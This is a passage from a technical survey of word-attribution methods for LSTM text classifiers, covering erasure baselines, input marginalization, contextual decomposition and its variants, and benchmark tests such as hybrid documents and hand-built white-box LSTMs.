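| Hypothesis contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Questions about photographs | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

Other workers compared each reduced text with the same number of words chosen at random. They preferred the reduced text in only 42% to 62% of cases, depending on the task.

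Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because the models were never trained to be uncertain about meaningless inputs. Models from earlier in training behaved the same way, so stopping training sooner wouldn't help. Attributions also changed abruptly as words were removed. In a question about a company that won free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after just one unimportant word was removed.

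Their remedy continues training on the original examples and on the reduced texts $\tilde{x}$ together, and maximises

$$
\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)
$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the labels, so the second term rewards uncertainty about reduced texts. Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed. The average lengths of the reduced texts rose to 5.0, 2.2 and 2.9 words, and a question previously reduced to "did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?" Workers did better on the new reduced texts in every row of the table except one. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts had no such benefit. But the reduced texts are still short, and hypotheses gained less than one word on average.

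The experiment doesn't show that the remaining words are irrelevant to the model. Feng and colleagues say that erasure correctly gives "Broncos" a low score, since the model didn't use the word, and that the fault lies with the model. The SNLI results also suggest that the remaining words can matter. Other researchers had shown that hypotheses in this dataset contain patterns that reveal the label without the first sentence. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced hypotheses to a model with a different architecture, it predicted the same label as the original model for 81.3% of them. Two models would be unlikely to agree so often if each responded arbitrarily to strange input. They had probably learned some of the same patterns, in which case a word such as "dancing" may have driven the prediction.

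The football question still shows a danger for attribution. Kim and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs lowered confidence, but Feng and colleagues found that they often left it high. Unfamiliarity can therefore either inflate a word's score or hide its importance, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for it.

### Averaging over plausible substitutes

One response is to keep every input close to real text. Harbecke and Alt, and Kim and colleagues, replace the missing word with words that a language model considers likely in that position. Both use BERT, a transformer trained to fill in masked words. Harbecke and Alt's method, OLM, gives word $x_i$ the attribution

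$$
R_i = f_k(x) - \sum_{\hat{x}_i} p_{\text{LM}}(\hat{x}_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f_k(x_{\setminus i}, \hat{x}_i)
$$

where $f_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's probability for a substitute. Kim and colleagues compute the same average but compare log-odds instead of probabilities. They call this input marginalization.

Trying all 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary would be slow, so Kim and colleagues skip words with a probability below 0.00001. This leaves 791 substitutes per position on average, and the resulting attributions correlate at 0.9999 with those from the full calculation. A 20-word sentence still takes about 15,800 runs of the classifier, roughly 750 times as many as plain erasure. Harbecke and Alt instead draw 100 samples per word.

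In the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only OLM and a related measure marked "forced" as important. When "warm" or "beautiful" replaced "forced", the classifier gave the review a probability close to 1 of being positive, even though "condescending" remained. Deletion couldn't reveal this, because it puts no other word in that position.

Kim and colleagues report better results than with zero vectors on film reviews:

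| Measure | Zero vector | Unknown-word token | Input marginalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve as top words are replaced (lower is better) | 0.528 | 0.517 | 0.497 |
| Average attribution of neutral words | 0.175 | – | 0.053 |
| Share of positive words among the ten highest attributions | 0.64 | – | 0.72 |

These results are modest evidence of faithfulness. The first measure replaces words with samples from BERT, so it defines absence in the same way as the method that scores better on it, and the difference in scores is small. The other two measures rely on human sentiment labels for words, so they test plausibility instead.

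Harbecke and Alt compared OLM with erasure on RoBERTa, another transformer. OLM's correlation with deletion was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low figure for grammar makes sense, because deleting a word often creates a grammatical error, while a likely substitute may repair one. The training data for that task also includes ungrammatical sentences, so the usual objection to deletion is weaker there. The correlations show that attributions depend on how a word's absence is represented, but they don't show which method is right.

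Resampling also makes the attribution depend on a second model, the one that supplies the replacement words. Kim and colleagues first used the standard BERT for this and then one adapted to film reviews. The classifier stayed the same, but the attribution of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They regard the new scores as more reasonable.

OLM necessarily gives predictable words low scores, because the original word cancels out of the average and the attribution can't exceed $1 - p_{\text{LM}}(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})$. If the language model assigns a word a probability of 0.95, its attribution is at most 0.05, however strongly the classifier responds to it. The method measures what the word adds to what is predictable from its context. Kim and colleagues show the benefit of this comparison with the example of "bit" before "disappointing", where "bit"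 counts against "negative" because a reviewer could have used a stronger word, such as "very".

### Making absence familiar through training

Hase and colleagues change the classifier instead. In Counterfactual Training, each text appears twice in its training batch, once complete and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. Both copies have the same label, so the model has to learn what to predict when words are missing.

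One study first compared ways of removing random words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa models with ordinary training, using accuracy as a sign of how familiar the inputs were to the models. Mask tokens and switching off attention to the missing words worked best. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 percentage points worse than mask tokens, and averaging over a language model's substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Counterfactual Training raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points and removed almost all the differences between the methods it was tried with. It lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets.

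Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at once, which may explain why their poor result for substitutes seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. With so little context, a language model may write a fluent sentence with a different meaning, which would lower accuracy even if the input looked normal. Kim and colleagues stopped at 20% in their test because they expected BERT to do worse with more words missing.

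Counterfactual Training also reduced the kind of behaviour that Feng and colleagues had found. On SNLI, a random search for small sets of words that preserve the prediction found sets that raised an ordinary model's confidence by 1.5 points on average. After Counterfactual Training, the best sets it found lowered confidence by 15.4 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it too easy to find a few words that appear to explain the whole prediction.

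Of the two training remedies, Feng and colleagues' pushes the model towards uncertainty on a shortened text, whereas Hase and colleagues' trains it to predict the original label. A model that learns to predict the original label well gives each label its probability given the remaining words. Erasing a word then measures how much that word improves on the best guess from the others. This defines a word's contribution clearly, but only for a newly trained model, so someone who has to explain an LSTM already in use would have to replace it.

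### Choosing a baseline in practice

After experimenting at length with integrated gradients, Murdoch and colleagues used a sequence of full stops as the baseline and divided each review's scores by their standard deviation. A full stop has a real word vector, but the network had presumably never processed a review made only of full stops. The rescaling makes reviews easier to compare, but the scores no longer satisfy completeness.

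Recent work has not settled on a single baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens and the average of all word vectors for RoBERTa, and prefers a baseline with an output near zero. *FRInGe* (2026) describes methods that average over many baselines drawn from the data. With real sentences as baselines, an attribution shows how a text differs from typical text, and averaging reduces the influence of any one baseline.

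*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the baseline for a model that saw it constantly during training. According to the paper, autoregressive models, which predict each word from earlier ones, have no such trained baseline. The same is true of ordinary LSTM language models. Even with a familiar mask token, the path of integrated gradients runs through mixtures of the mask's embedding and the word's, which no text contains.

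Two methods change words slightly instead of removing them. *Noiser* (2025) adds noise to word vectors, small enough to preserve the prediction. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) swaps a token for one with a similar vector and tests whether the responses change by more than their normal random variation. Small changes keep the input closer to familiar text, but they don't show how the prediction would change without the word. If replacing "masterpiece" with "masterwork" leaves a positive prediction unchanged, "masterpiece" could still be the whole reason for that prediction.

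### What would settle the dispute

Deletion tests alone can't settle what it means for a word to be absent, because they also need a way to remove inputs. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), which is about images, proves that this choice changes which attribution method does best, even for a linear model. If the test sets input $x_i$ to zero, the score falls by $w_i x_i$, so gradient times input gives the best possible order for removing inputs. If the test adds noise $\xi$ instead, the score changes by $w_i \xi$, which doesn't depend on $x_i$, so a different order is best.

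One could test Hase and colleagues' argument by training several LSTMs on the same reviews with different random starting weights, then comparing their attributions on sentences where their scores agree. For each method of removing a word (zero vectors, deletion, unknown-word tokens or substitutes), the attributions should agree across networks if they reflect what the networks learned from the data. If they vary much more with zero vectors than with substitutes, the objection about unfamiliar inputs holds for LSTMs. Repeating the test on networks trained with randomly masked words would show how much familiarity with such inputs reduces the variation.

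Stable attributions could still differ from one kind of absence to another, in which case the kind to use depends on the purpose of the attribution. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* recommends asking what one wants to measure differences against.

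## Whether a word has a contribution apart from its phrase

Removing a word leaves all the others in place, so the change in score measures the word's effect in that context. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should describe this effect. One example is "used to be my favorite", a phrase Murdoch and colleagues found in a Yelp review. On one view, "favorite" is a positive word and its context reverses it, so an explanation should show both the praise and the reversal. On the other, "favorite" is part of what makes the phrase a complaint, so here it supports the negative prediction or has no effect.

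The two views measure different quantities. Suppose a model's score for "positive" is 2 for "favorite", −0.5 for "used to be my", −1.5 for the whole phrase and 0 for an empty text. The contribution of "favorite" in context is the change in score when it is added to the other words, which is −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1. Its contribution alone is the change when it is added to an empty text, which is 2 − 0 = 2. Both numbers describe the model correctly, and the first minus the second, −3, is the interaction between "favorite" and the other words.

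Erasure measures the contribution of a word or phrase in context, while the original CD is meant to measure it in isolation. The generalized version by Jumelet and colleagues takes more account of context, because it measures a phrase's signal after the actual gates have scaled it.

### Four tests of contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD against four other methods on LSTMs for film and Yelp reviews. They first correlated each word's attribution with its weight in a logistic regression trained on the same task. The first two columns of numbers give these correlations, and the last column gives the results of a test on long phrases, described below.

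| Method | Words, film reviews | Words, Yelp | Long phrases, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Erasure | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

The Yelp figures come from texts of at most 40 words, although the average review has 160.

In a second test, Murdoch and colleagues looked for more cases like "favorite" by searching the Yelp reviews for strongly positive or negative phrases of up to five words that contain a shorter phrase of the opposite sentiment. They took sentiment scores from a logistic regression on short word sequences and kept phrases that scored above 1.5 or below −1.5. The positive and negative subphrases had clearly different score distributions under CD but nearly identical ones under the other four methods. CD scored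 "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or highly negative. The paper plots the distributions but gives no number for how far apart they are.

For the third test, they used the human phrase labels in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank to select reviews in which a phrase between one and two thirds of the review's length had the opposite label from the whole review. One such review praises the actress Robin Tunney and then complains about her choices, and only CD marked the praise as positive.

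The last column of the table measures how well each method separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. It gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two groups' scores. CD's 0.74 means that at some threshold, the share of positive phrases scoring above it is 74 percentage points higher than the share of negative phrases. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases, and cell decomposition tended to score the negative phrases higher than the positive ones.

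Integrated gradients does almost as well as CD on the words of film reviews but much worse on long phrases, while gradient times input does the reverse. The two tests evidently don't measure the same quality. The low scores for long phrases also aren't necessarily errors, since praise before a "but" may add little support for "positive" in a review that the LSTM classifies as negative.

The fourth test concerned negation. From the treebank's training set, Murdoch and colleagues took phrases of fewer than ten words that divide into two parts. The first part had to contain one of 11 negation terms, such as "not", "lacks" or "never", in its first two words. The second part had to have a positive or negative label. Because the labels are noisy, they also accepted cases in which the whole phrase had a non-neutral label and the second part merely contained a non-neutral phrase. They then computed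 the interaction:

$$
\text{CD}(\text{whole phrase}) - \text{CD}(\text{negation term}) - \text{CD}(\text{negated part})
$$

CD clearly separated negations that make a phrase positive ("isn't a bad film") from those that make it negative ("isn't very interesting"). Both groups lay near the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions in phrases shorter than five words, whereas with erasure they overlapped around zero. This is good evidence that the LSTM had learned to negate these phrases, but weaker evidence about new text, because the phrases came from the training set.

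### Are context-free standards fair?

Arras and colleagues object to both the phrase tests and the comparison with logistic regression because these standards leave out context that the LSTM can use. The weight for a short word sequence and the human label for a phrase don't depend on the rest of the sentence. If "favorite" lowers the LSTM's score for "positive" in this review, a method that correctly reports this will fail the second test.

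CD's developers could best reply that they were asking about a word's contribution on its own, so the standard should ignore context. They also expected only a meaningful relationship with the linear weights, not identical values, and the linear model was nearly as accurate as the LSTM on Yelp (94.3% against 95.4%). The negation test is harder to dismiss than the others because the label of the whole phrase reflects the negation.

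This reply justifies the question but doesn't show that CD gives the correct answer. The linear model and the human labels show what "favorite" usually means, and this LSTM may have learned something else. The LSTM itself is a better standard, since one can give it "favorite" as a complete text and compute the class score. Arras and colleagues did something similar when they generated phrases such as "not good", choosing the sentiment words by how the LSTM classified each word in isolation.

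Context also doesn't always turn a positive word into evidence for the negative class. In those generated phrases, signal-take-all LRP gave the positive word an average score of −1.4 for the "negative" class, so the word still counted as evidence against that class. A method can therefore score words in context and still treat "favorite" as positive.

One study compares CD with a standard that does depend on the sentence. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, measured the interaction between two words $A$ and $B$ in an LSTM language model, using the phrase parts of the hidden state that CD assigns to each word and to the pair:

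$$
\text{DI}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A \cup B} - (h_A + h_B) \rVert}{\lVert h_{A \cup B} \rVert}
$$

Saphra and Lopez trained the model on Wikipedia text and applied it to sentences with known grammatical structure. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one grammatical link away from "questions" and four from "the". Words closer together in the sentence generally interacted more, so they compared only pairs the same number of words apart. Interaction still tended to fall as the number of grammatical links grew. Neither CD nor the language model's training used the grammatical structure, so this result supports the view that CD's interactions reflect how the LSTM combines words.

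The measure has weaknesses, however. It becomes very large when two contributions cancel, and for "not good" in the constructed network it is 6.4. Saphra and Lopez also point out that CD's split between a phrase and its interactions can be wrong even when the two parts add up almost perfectly to the hidden state, with an average error below 0.001% in the class scores.

They also found that an LSTM may not learn to use a word separately from its phrase. In artificial data, one symbol predicted another several positions later, as "either" predicts "or". LSTMs that had always seen familiar sequences between the two symbols did badly when the sequence was new. These LSTMs had learned the rule faster than LSTMs trained with unfamiliar sequences, but in them the first symbol interacted strongly with the sequence after it. How much a word contributes alone can therefore depend on the training data.

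### Trees of phrases

A 20-word sentence has 210 phrases of consecutive words, too many for anyone to inspect. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, select some of them with a method called agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD):

1. Compute the CD score of every single word.
2. Add the highest-scoring words to the tree, using a threshold relative to the top score.
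3. Extend each selected word or phrase by one neighbouring word, and give the longer phrase a priority equal to its CD score minus the score of the phrase it came from.
4. Add the candidates with the highest priorities, extend those in turn, and continue until the tree contains every word.

For "not very good", the tree shows that "very good" is more positive than "good", and that adding "not" makes the phrase negative. Singh and colleagues also used a tree to find an error. The LSTM correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase about failing to lift the film "out of the ordinary" as negative. It then scored the two phrases together as positive, so the mistake was in how it combined them.

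Singh and colleagues call the priority in step 3 an interaction score, but it also includes the new word's own contribution. If "great" scores 2, "fun" scores 1 and "great fun" scores 3, the priority of adding "fun" to "great" is 1 even though the interaction is zero. A branch can therefore appear in the tree without an interaction, so users have to compare the scores to find interactions.

They tested the trees by asking eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning class to tell an accurate model from a weaker version with some of its weights randomly shuffled. For film reviews, shuffling 25% of the weights lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question showed explanations of two sentences, one that only the first model classified correctly and one that only the second did, so students couldn't just choose the model with the right answer. They answered three questions per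 dataset for each of ACD, CD, integrated gradients and erasure.

On film reviews, students did better than chance only with ACD and CD. They did significantly better with ACD than with integrated gradients or erasure, but not significantly better than with CD. These results, from only 33 answers per method, are some evidence that phrase scores help, but not that arranging them in a tree helps.

The students also ranked the four explanations of correct predictions by how much each made them trust the accurate model. On film reviews, ACD ranked significantly higher than the other three. This is evidence only of plausibility, since a misleading but attractive tree could also inspire trust.

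The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a later method that works with any architecture and builds the tree from the top down by detecting interactions.

### Averaging over contexts

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, accept that an explanation should report what a phrase contributes on its own, but argue that CD doesn't measure this. Such a score shouldn't change when the other words do, but CD's linearization makes it change. Suppose a phrase supplies 2 to the input of a $\tanh$. CD gives the phrase a share of 1.244 if the context supplies −1, but 0.599 if the context supplies +1. CD also doesn't decompose the output gate, so the context affects the score there too.

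Their alternative is to average over possible contexts. Let $u$ be the phrase, $\hat{n}$ a sampled replacement for the neighbouring words, and $r$ the rest of the sentence. The contribution of the phrase is

$$
\phi(u) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{n}} \big[ s(u, \hat{n}, r) - s(\varnothing, \hat{n}, r) \big]
$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the phrase is masked. If the replaced region covers the whole sentence, the result no longer depends on the original context at all.

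Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) computes this average directly. It samples new neighbours for the phrase from a language model trained on the classifier's training texts, runs the classifier on each sample with the phrase and again with padding in its place, and averages the differences in output. Unlike the methods of Kim and colleagues and of Harbecke and Alt, which sample replacements for the word under study, SOC samples replacements for the words around it. Jin and colleagues used 20 samples of 10 neighbouring words, so each phrase takes 40 runs of the classifier.

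Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD) applies the same idea inside the network. It records the values $h$ that enter each activation function in $K$ sampled contexts, and replaces CD's linearization with

$$
\beta' = \frac{1}{K} \sum_h \big[ \sigma(h) - \sigma(h - \beta) \big]
$$

where $\sigma$ stands for any activation function. In the $\tanh$ example, if half the samples supply −1 and half supply +1, the phrase receives 0.878 whatever its actual context. SCD treats products of gates and signals in the same way, so a phrase also gets credit for its average effect on the signals of other words.

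A word's average contribution over contexts differs slightly from its contribution alone. Suppose that in the constructed network, "good" follows "not" in 10% of the samples, a word like "very" that leaves $h = -0.5$ in 20%, and a word that leaves $h = 0$ in the rest. SOC then gives "good" 0.660, compared with 0.705 under CD. For "not", suppose that half the samples continue with a signal of 0.8 and half with −0.8. The word lowers the score by 0.609 in the first half and raises it by 0.609 in the second, so its average is zero, although it has a large effect in every sample.

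Jin and colleagues compared the methods on LSTMs for film reviews, Yelp reviews and TACRED, a dataset for identifying how two people or organisations in a sentence are related. The columns for words again give correlations with the weights of a linear model. The column for phrases gives correlations with the treebank's human labels, which they did not use to train the LSTM.

| Method | Film reviews, words | Film reviews, phrases | Yelp, words | TACRED, words |
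|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Phrase as the whole input | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients with SHAP | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| CD | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| CD with ACD's revised rules | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Average over contexts in the training texts | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| SCD | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| SOC | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

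SCD and SOC improve on CD in every column. CD does slightly worse than erasure on film reviews, so its large lead in the tests by Murdoch and colleagues didn't carry over to this LSTM. This LSTM was also less accurate than theirs (82% against 87.2%). The very low figures for ACD's rules are little evidence against its trees, because Singh and colleagues wrote the revised activation rule for ReLU, which is 0 at an input of zero, whereas a sigmoid gate is 0.5 there.

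The second row is the least favorable comparison for all these methods. Running the LSTM on the phrase alone takes one pass and no theory of decomposition, yet it matches or beats CD on film and Yelp reviews and comes close to SCD and SOC.

Arras and colleagues' objection also applies to this comparison, because it uses the same standards. Averaging over contexts also brings scores closer to a context-free standard almost automatically. When Jin and colleagues averaged each word's scores over all 2,210 test sentences, CD's correlation for words in film reviews rose from 0.62 to 0.70, while SOC's rose only from 0.72 to 0.74. Averaging CD's scores too therefore removes about half of SOC's lead on words but hardly changes its lead on phrases.

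Jin and colleagues argue against relying on the LSTM's output for a phrase run by itself, because the LSTM never trained on fragments. To show the problem, they trained another LSTM on the normal examples plus single words with reversed labels. It classified reviews as accurately as before, but the correlation for words run by themselves fell to −0.38, while the correlations for SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60. However, this LSTM does give an isolated "excellent" the wrong class, so running the word by itself accurately shows how the model treats that one-word text. The experiment shows that a word's effect as a complete text can differ from its average effect within sentences, and "contribution alone" could mean either.

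### What a single score per word leaves out

Dividing the interaction among the words, as Shapley values do, avoids a choice between a word's roles but loses information. A correct sentiment model has to treat "never fails to engage us" as praise, even though either "never" or "fails to" alone would make it a complaint. The score for "negative" is therefore an exclusive-or, equal to 1 if exactly one of the two expressions is present and 0 otherwise. This is difficult for real models. The LSTM that Arras and colleagues studied classified "never engages us" correctly but misclassified "it never fails to engage us", perhaps because the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed "never".

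The table compares word scores for the constructed "not good" network with those for a model that computes this exclusive-or correctly. The first three columns of numbers explain the score for "positive", and the others explain the score for "negative".

| Measure | "not" | "good" | Interaction | "never" | "fails to" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −0.609 | 0.095 | – | −1 | −1 | – |
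| Shapley values | −0.305 | 0.400 | – | 0 | 0 | – |
| Contribution alone | 0 | 0.705 | −0.609 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The Shapley values of "never" and "fails to" are both zero, as they would be if the model ignored both expressions. Erasure correctly shows that deleting either one would turn the praise into a complaint, but its scores would be the same if each expression independently lowered the model's score by 1. Only the last row shows that each is evidence for "negative" and that together they cancel.

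Any rule for dividing the interaction between the words loses information. With the score of the empty text fixed at zero, a model of two words has three independent scores, one for each word and one for the pair, and two numbers can't represent all three. For 20 words there are more than a million such scores, so a tree of phrases also leaves out most of them. ACD considers only neighbouring words, so an interaction between the first and last words of a sentence appears only in the phrase that covers the whole sentence.

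### Which question to ask

A blogger whose post was removed wants to know which words to change, and so needs to know what each word contributed in the context of that post. Erasure measures this for a single word. If two words interact, the blogger also needs to know the effect of removing both together.

An auditor may want to know how a classifier treats a surname or the name of a religion in general. One sentence is not enough to show this, but SOC's average over contexts comes closer. The auditor should also check how much the individual samples differ, since a name that raises the score in some contexts and lowers it in others could average zero.

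A developer trying to correct a wrong prediction needs scores for both the parts of a phrase and their interaction. If the LSTM scores "favorite" and "used to be" sensibly but combines them badly, more training examples of single sentiment words are unlikely to help, but examples of such combinations might. CD and SCD can suggest where the combination fails, and the developer can check by running the LSTM on the same phrase in several ordinary sentences.

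## Tests in which the right answer is known

LRP ranked "screen" and "wall" among the strongest signs of a "very positive" film review. The ranking alone couldn't show whether LRP had misrepresented the model or the model had really relied on those words. Researchers disagree about how to distinguish the two cases.

One way to test an attribution method is to set up a case where researchers know the right attribution in advance. The LSTMs that added and subtracted numbers were such a case, but their inputs weren't text. For text, researchers have relied on what an accurate model ought to use, built networks by hand, or planted cues in the training data.

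### Hybrid documents and subject–verb agreement

Poerner and colleagues devised two tests that need no human annotation. For hybrid documents, they split test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time. Each word keeps the class of the document it came from. A classifier assigns a class $f(X)$ to the hybrid document $X$, and an attribution method explains that class. If $t^*$ is the position of the word with the highest attribution and $y(t^*)$ is the class of its source, the method scores a hit when

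$$
y(t^*) = f(X)
$$

Pointing-game accuracy, a measure borrowed from computer vision, is the share of hits. In one example, a network assigned a hybrid of newsgroup posts to the group on Middle Eastern politics. A gradient method scored "denominational" highest, but that word came from a post in another group, so this counted as a miss.

The documents were Yelp reviews, which had two classes, and newsgroup posts, which had 20. Poerner and colleagues discarded hybrids whose predicted class matched none of the ten sentences. This removed 14% to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids but almost none of the Yelp ones.

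In the agreement test, a network processes a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. When the prediction is right, an attribution method scores a hit if it gives the subject the highest attribution. Nearby words may not be enough to identify the subject. For example, "The children in the green house said that the big telescope" needs a singular verb next, but replacing "said that" with "who broke" makes the verb plural.

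The study covered GRUs, LSTMs, a convolutional network and two quasi-recurrent networks, which compute their gates by convolution. The GRU and LSTM reached about 96% accuracy on Yelp, 73% on newsgroups and 99% on agreement.

Poerner and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, LIMSSE. It adapts LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on versions of the input with random words missing. To preserve word order, LIMSSE instead draws 3,000 substrings of one to six consecutive words and runs the network on each substring $Z_n$ as a complete text. It then finds one weight per word so that the weights in each substring add up as nearly as possible to its class score:

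$$
\hat{v} = \arg\min_v \sum_n \big( z_n \cdot v - s_k(Z_n) \big)^2
$$

The vector $z_n$ contains a 1 for each word in the substring and a 0 for each word outside it. The fitted weights $\hat{v}$ are the attributions.

Here are the pointing-game accuracies in per cent. The last-word baseline always picks the word just before the verb.

| Method | LSTM: Yelp | Newsgroups | Agreement | GRU: Yelp | Newsgroups | Agreement |
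|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 91 | 79 | 86 | 92 | 82 | 90 |
| DeepLIFT | 94 | 78 | 85 | 91 | 82 | 91 |
| Cell decomposition | 92 | 77 | 86 | 79 | 75 | 84 |
| Occlusion, one word | 74 | 60 | 86 | 80 | 78 | 91 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 93 | 74 | 63 | 92 | 78 | 64 |
| Omission, one word | 85 | 54 | 79 | 79 | 78 | 81 |
| Omission, seven words | 91 | 77 | 66 | 92 | 79 | 76 |
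| Gradient times input | 81 | 59 | 73 | 88 | 79 | 81 |
| Integrated gradients | 85 | 60 | 78 | 84 | 81 | 90 |
| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 67 | 94 | 85 | 62 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 27 | 69 | 20 | 27 |
| Last word | – | – | 66 | – | – | 66 |

The Yelp results are less informative than the newsgroup results because choosing a random word already scores about 70% on Yelp. This baseline is high because the classifier usually picks the class that most of the sentences came from. In the agreement test, the subject is right before the verb in two thirds of the sentences, so LRP's score of 86% means it found the subject in at least 59% of the others.

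LRP and DeepLIFT are within five points of the best method in every column. Integrated gradients hardly improved on gradient times input for the LSTM on newsgroups. This surprised Poerner and colleagues, who suspect that the LSTM needs more than the 50 steps they used. Cell decomposition did well on the LSTM but worse on the GRU. They point out that it detects only information that travels along the additive path through memory, and that GRUs often reorganise their memory abruptly.

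### Why LIMSSE wins on documents and fails on agreement

LIMSSE has the highest accuracy in three of the four document columns, but on the agreement test it does no better than picking the last word. Short indicators usually determine the topic or sentiment of a document. LIMSSE finds them easily because a substring of up to six words can contain one without most of the conflicting sentences around it.

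The subject of a verb depends on the structure of the whole sentence. In "detailed information about the return of the christian religion to the islands", LIMSSE highlighted singular nouns whether or not they were the subject. A substring containing only "the christian religion" takes a singular verb, so LIMSSE correctly measures the effect of those words by themselves, which differs from their effect in the full sentence.

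The networks' mistakes offer some support for this explanation. On about 20,000 sentences where a network predicted the wrong number, Poerner and colleagues counted any noun with the predicted number as a hit. LIMSSE scored 55% for the LSTM, slightly above LRP's 52%. LIMSSE therefore seems weak at choosing among nouns of the same number rather than at finding nouns that suggest the prediction.

Erasure shows a similar trade-off as its window grows. Widening the window from one word to seven improves occlusion on the LSTM from 74% to 93% on Yelp, where several words often carry the same evidence. On agreement, the result drops from 86% to 63% because a wide window makes it harder to distinguish the subject from its neighbours.

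Omitting single words does worse than occlusion on agreement for all four recurrent networks, perhaps because a missing word disrupts syntax more than a placeholder does. For example, deleting "who" from "the children who broke the telescope" turns "broke" into the main verb. The network may respond strongly to this new structure, and "who" could then score higher than "children".

### When the model uses another cue

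Poerner and colleagues concede that their right answers have exceptions. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb is plural. If the network used it, a faithful method should mark "few", but the test would count this as an error. Likewise, a positive review may contain a complaint. If that complaint leads the classifier to label a hybrid document negative, the test counts a method that correctly marks the complaint as wrong.

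They argue that these exceptions make the absolute accuracies unreliable but still allow comparisons between methods. That is true if the exceptions lower every method's accuracy by about the same amount. But a method biased toward nouns would have an advantage on the agreement test whenever the network relied on something else.

How often networks rely on something other than the subject probably depends on how they were trained. In Hao's study of a language model, "The" often received more relevance than the subject. Poerner and colleagues, however, trained their networks only to predict the number of the verb. They also replaced every word outside the 10,000 most common with a part-of-speech tag, and a noun's tag gives its number. Both choices make a network more likely to use the subject, so assuming that it does is safer for their networks than for language models in general.

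### LSTMs with weights set by hand

Another way to know what a network uses is to choose its weights. In Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, four hand-built networks solve three tasks on strings of symbols without error:

| Task | Network | Expected attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string have more a's than b's? | One counter | Equal size for every letter, opposite signs for a and b |
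| Does it contain a, then later b (or b–c, c–d, d–c)? | Seven counters | Nonzero only for letters in such a pair |
| The same | Finite-state automaton | The same |
| Which closing bracket must come next? | A stack of open brackets | Largest for the last unclosed bracket |

The network that compares a's and b's has a single memory entry. Its gates are all $\sigma(50)$, which is almost exactly 1, so the memory keeps everything written to it. The candidate is $v = \tanh(0.5) = 0.462$ for an "a" and −0.462 for a "b". The score for "true" is the $\tanh$ of the final memory, and the score for "false" is fixed at 0.216. For "aaabb", the memory rises to 1.386 and falls back to 0.462. The score for "true" is then 0.432, which is above 0.216, so the network correctly outputs "true".

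Hao tested occlusion, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP with signal-take-all. Only gradient times input and integrated gradients fully matched the expected attributions, and they did so only on this counting task. Occlusion gave the right signs but unequal sizes. In "aaabb", replacing an "a" lowers the score by 0.432 and replacing a "b" raises it by 0.296, because the final $\tanh$ flattens as the memory grows. The plain gradient gave every letter zero because Hao added up the signed slopes for each input vector, and here the slopes for the two letters cancel. The squared gradient would have given every letter the same positive value.

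The network with seven counters shows how much the expected answer depends on what one means by a contribution. Four counters record the letters seen so far. The other three record letters that complete one of the required pairs, and their input gates open only after the right earlier letter. For the string "ab", the "a" opens a gate and the "b" supplies the signal. Calculating the three views from Hao's weights gives:

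| Method | "a" | "b" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.53 | 0.53 | – |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0 | 0.53 | – |
| CD | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

Hao did not include CD among the five methods but suggests it and DeepLIFT for future tests. CD's result here describes the network well, because neither letter alone completes a pair. But Hao expects nonzero scores for both letters, so CD's word scores would fail by that standard, as LRP's did. Erasure gives both letters nonzero scores in "ab", but in "aacb" it gives each "a" zero, because either one is enough to complete the pair.

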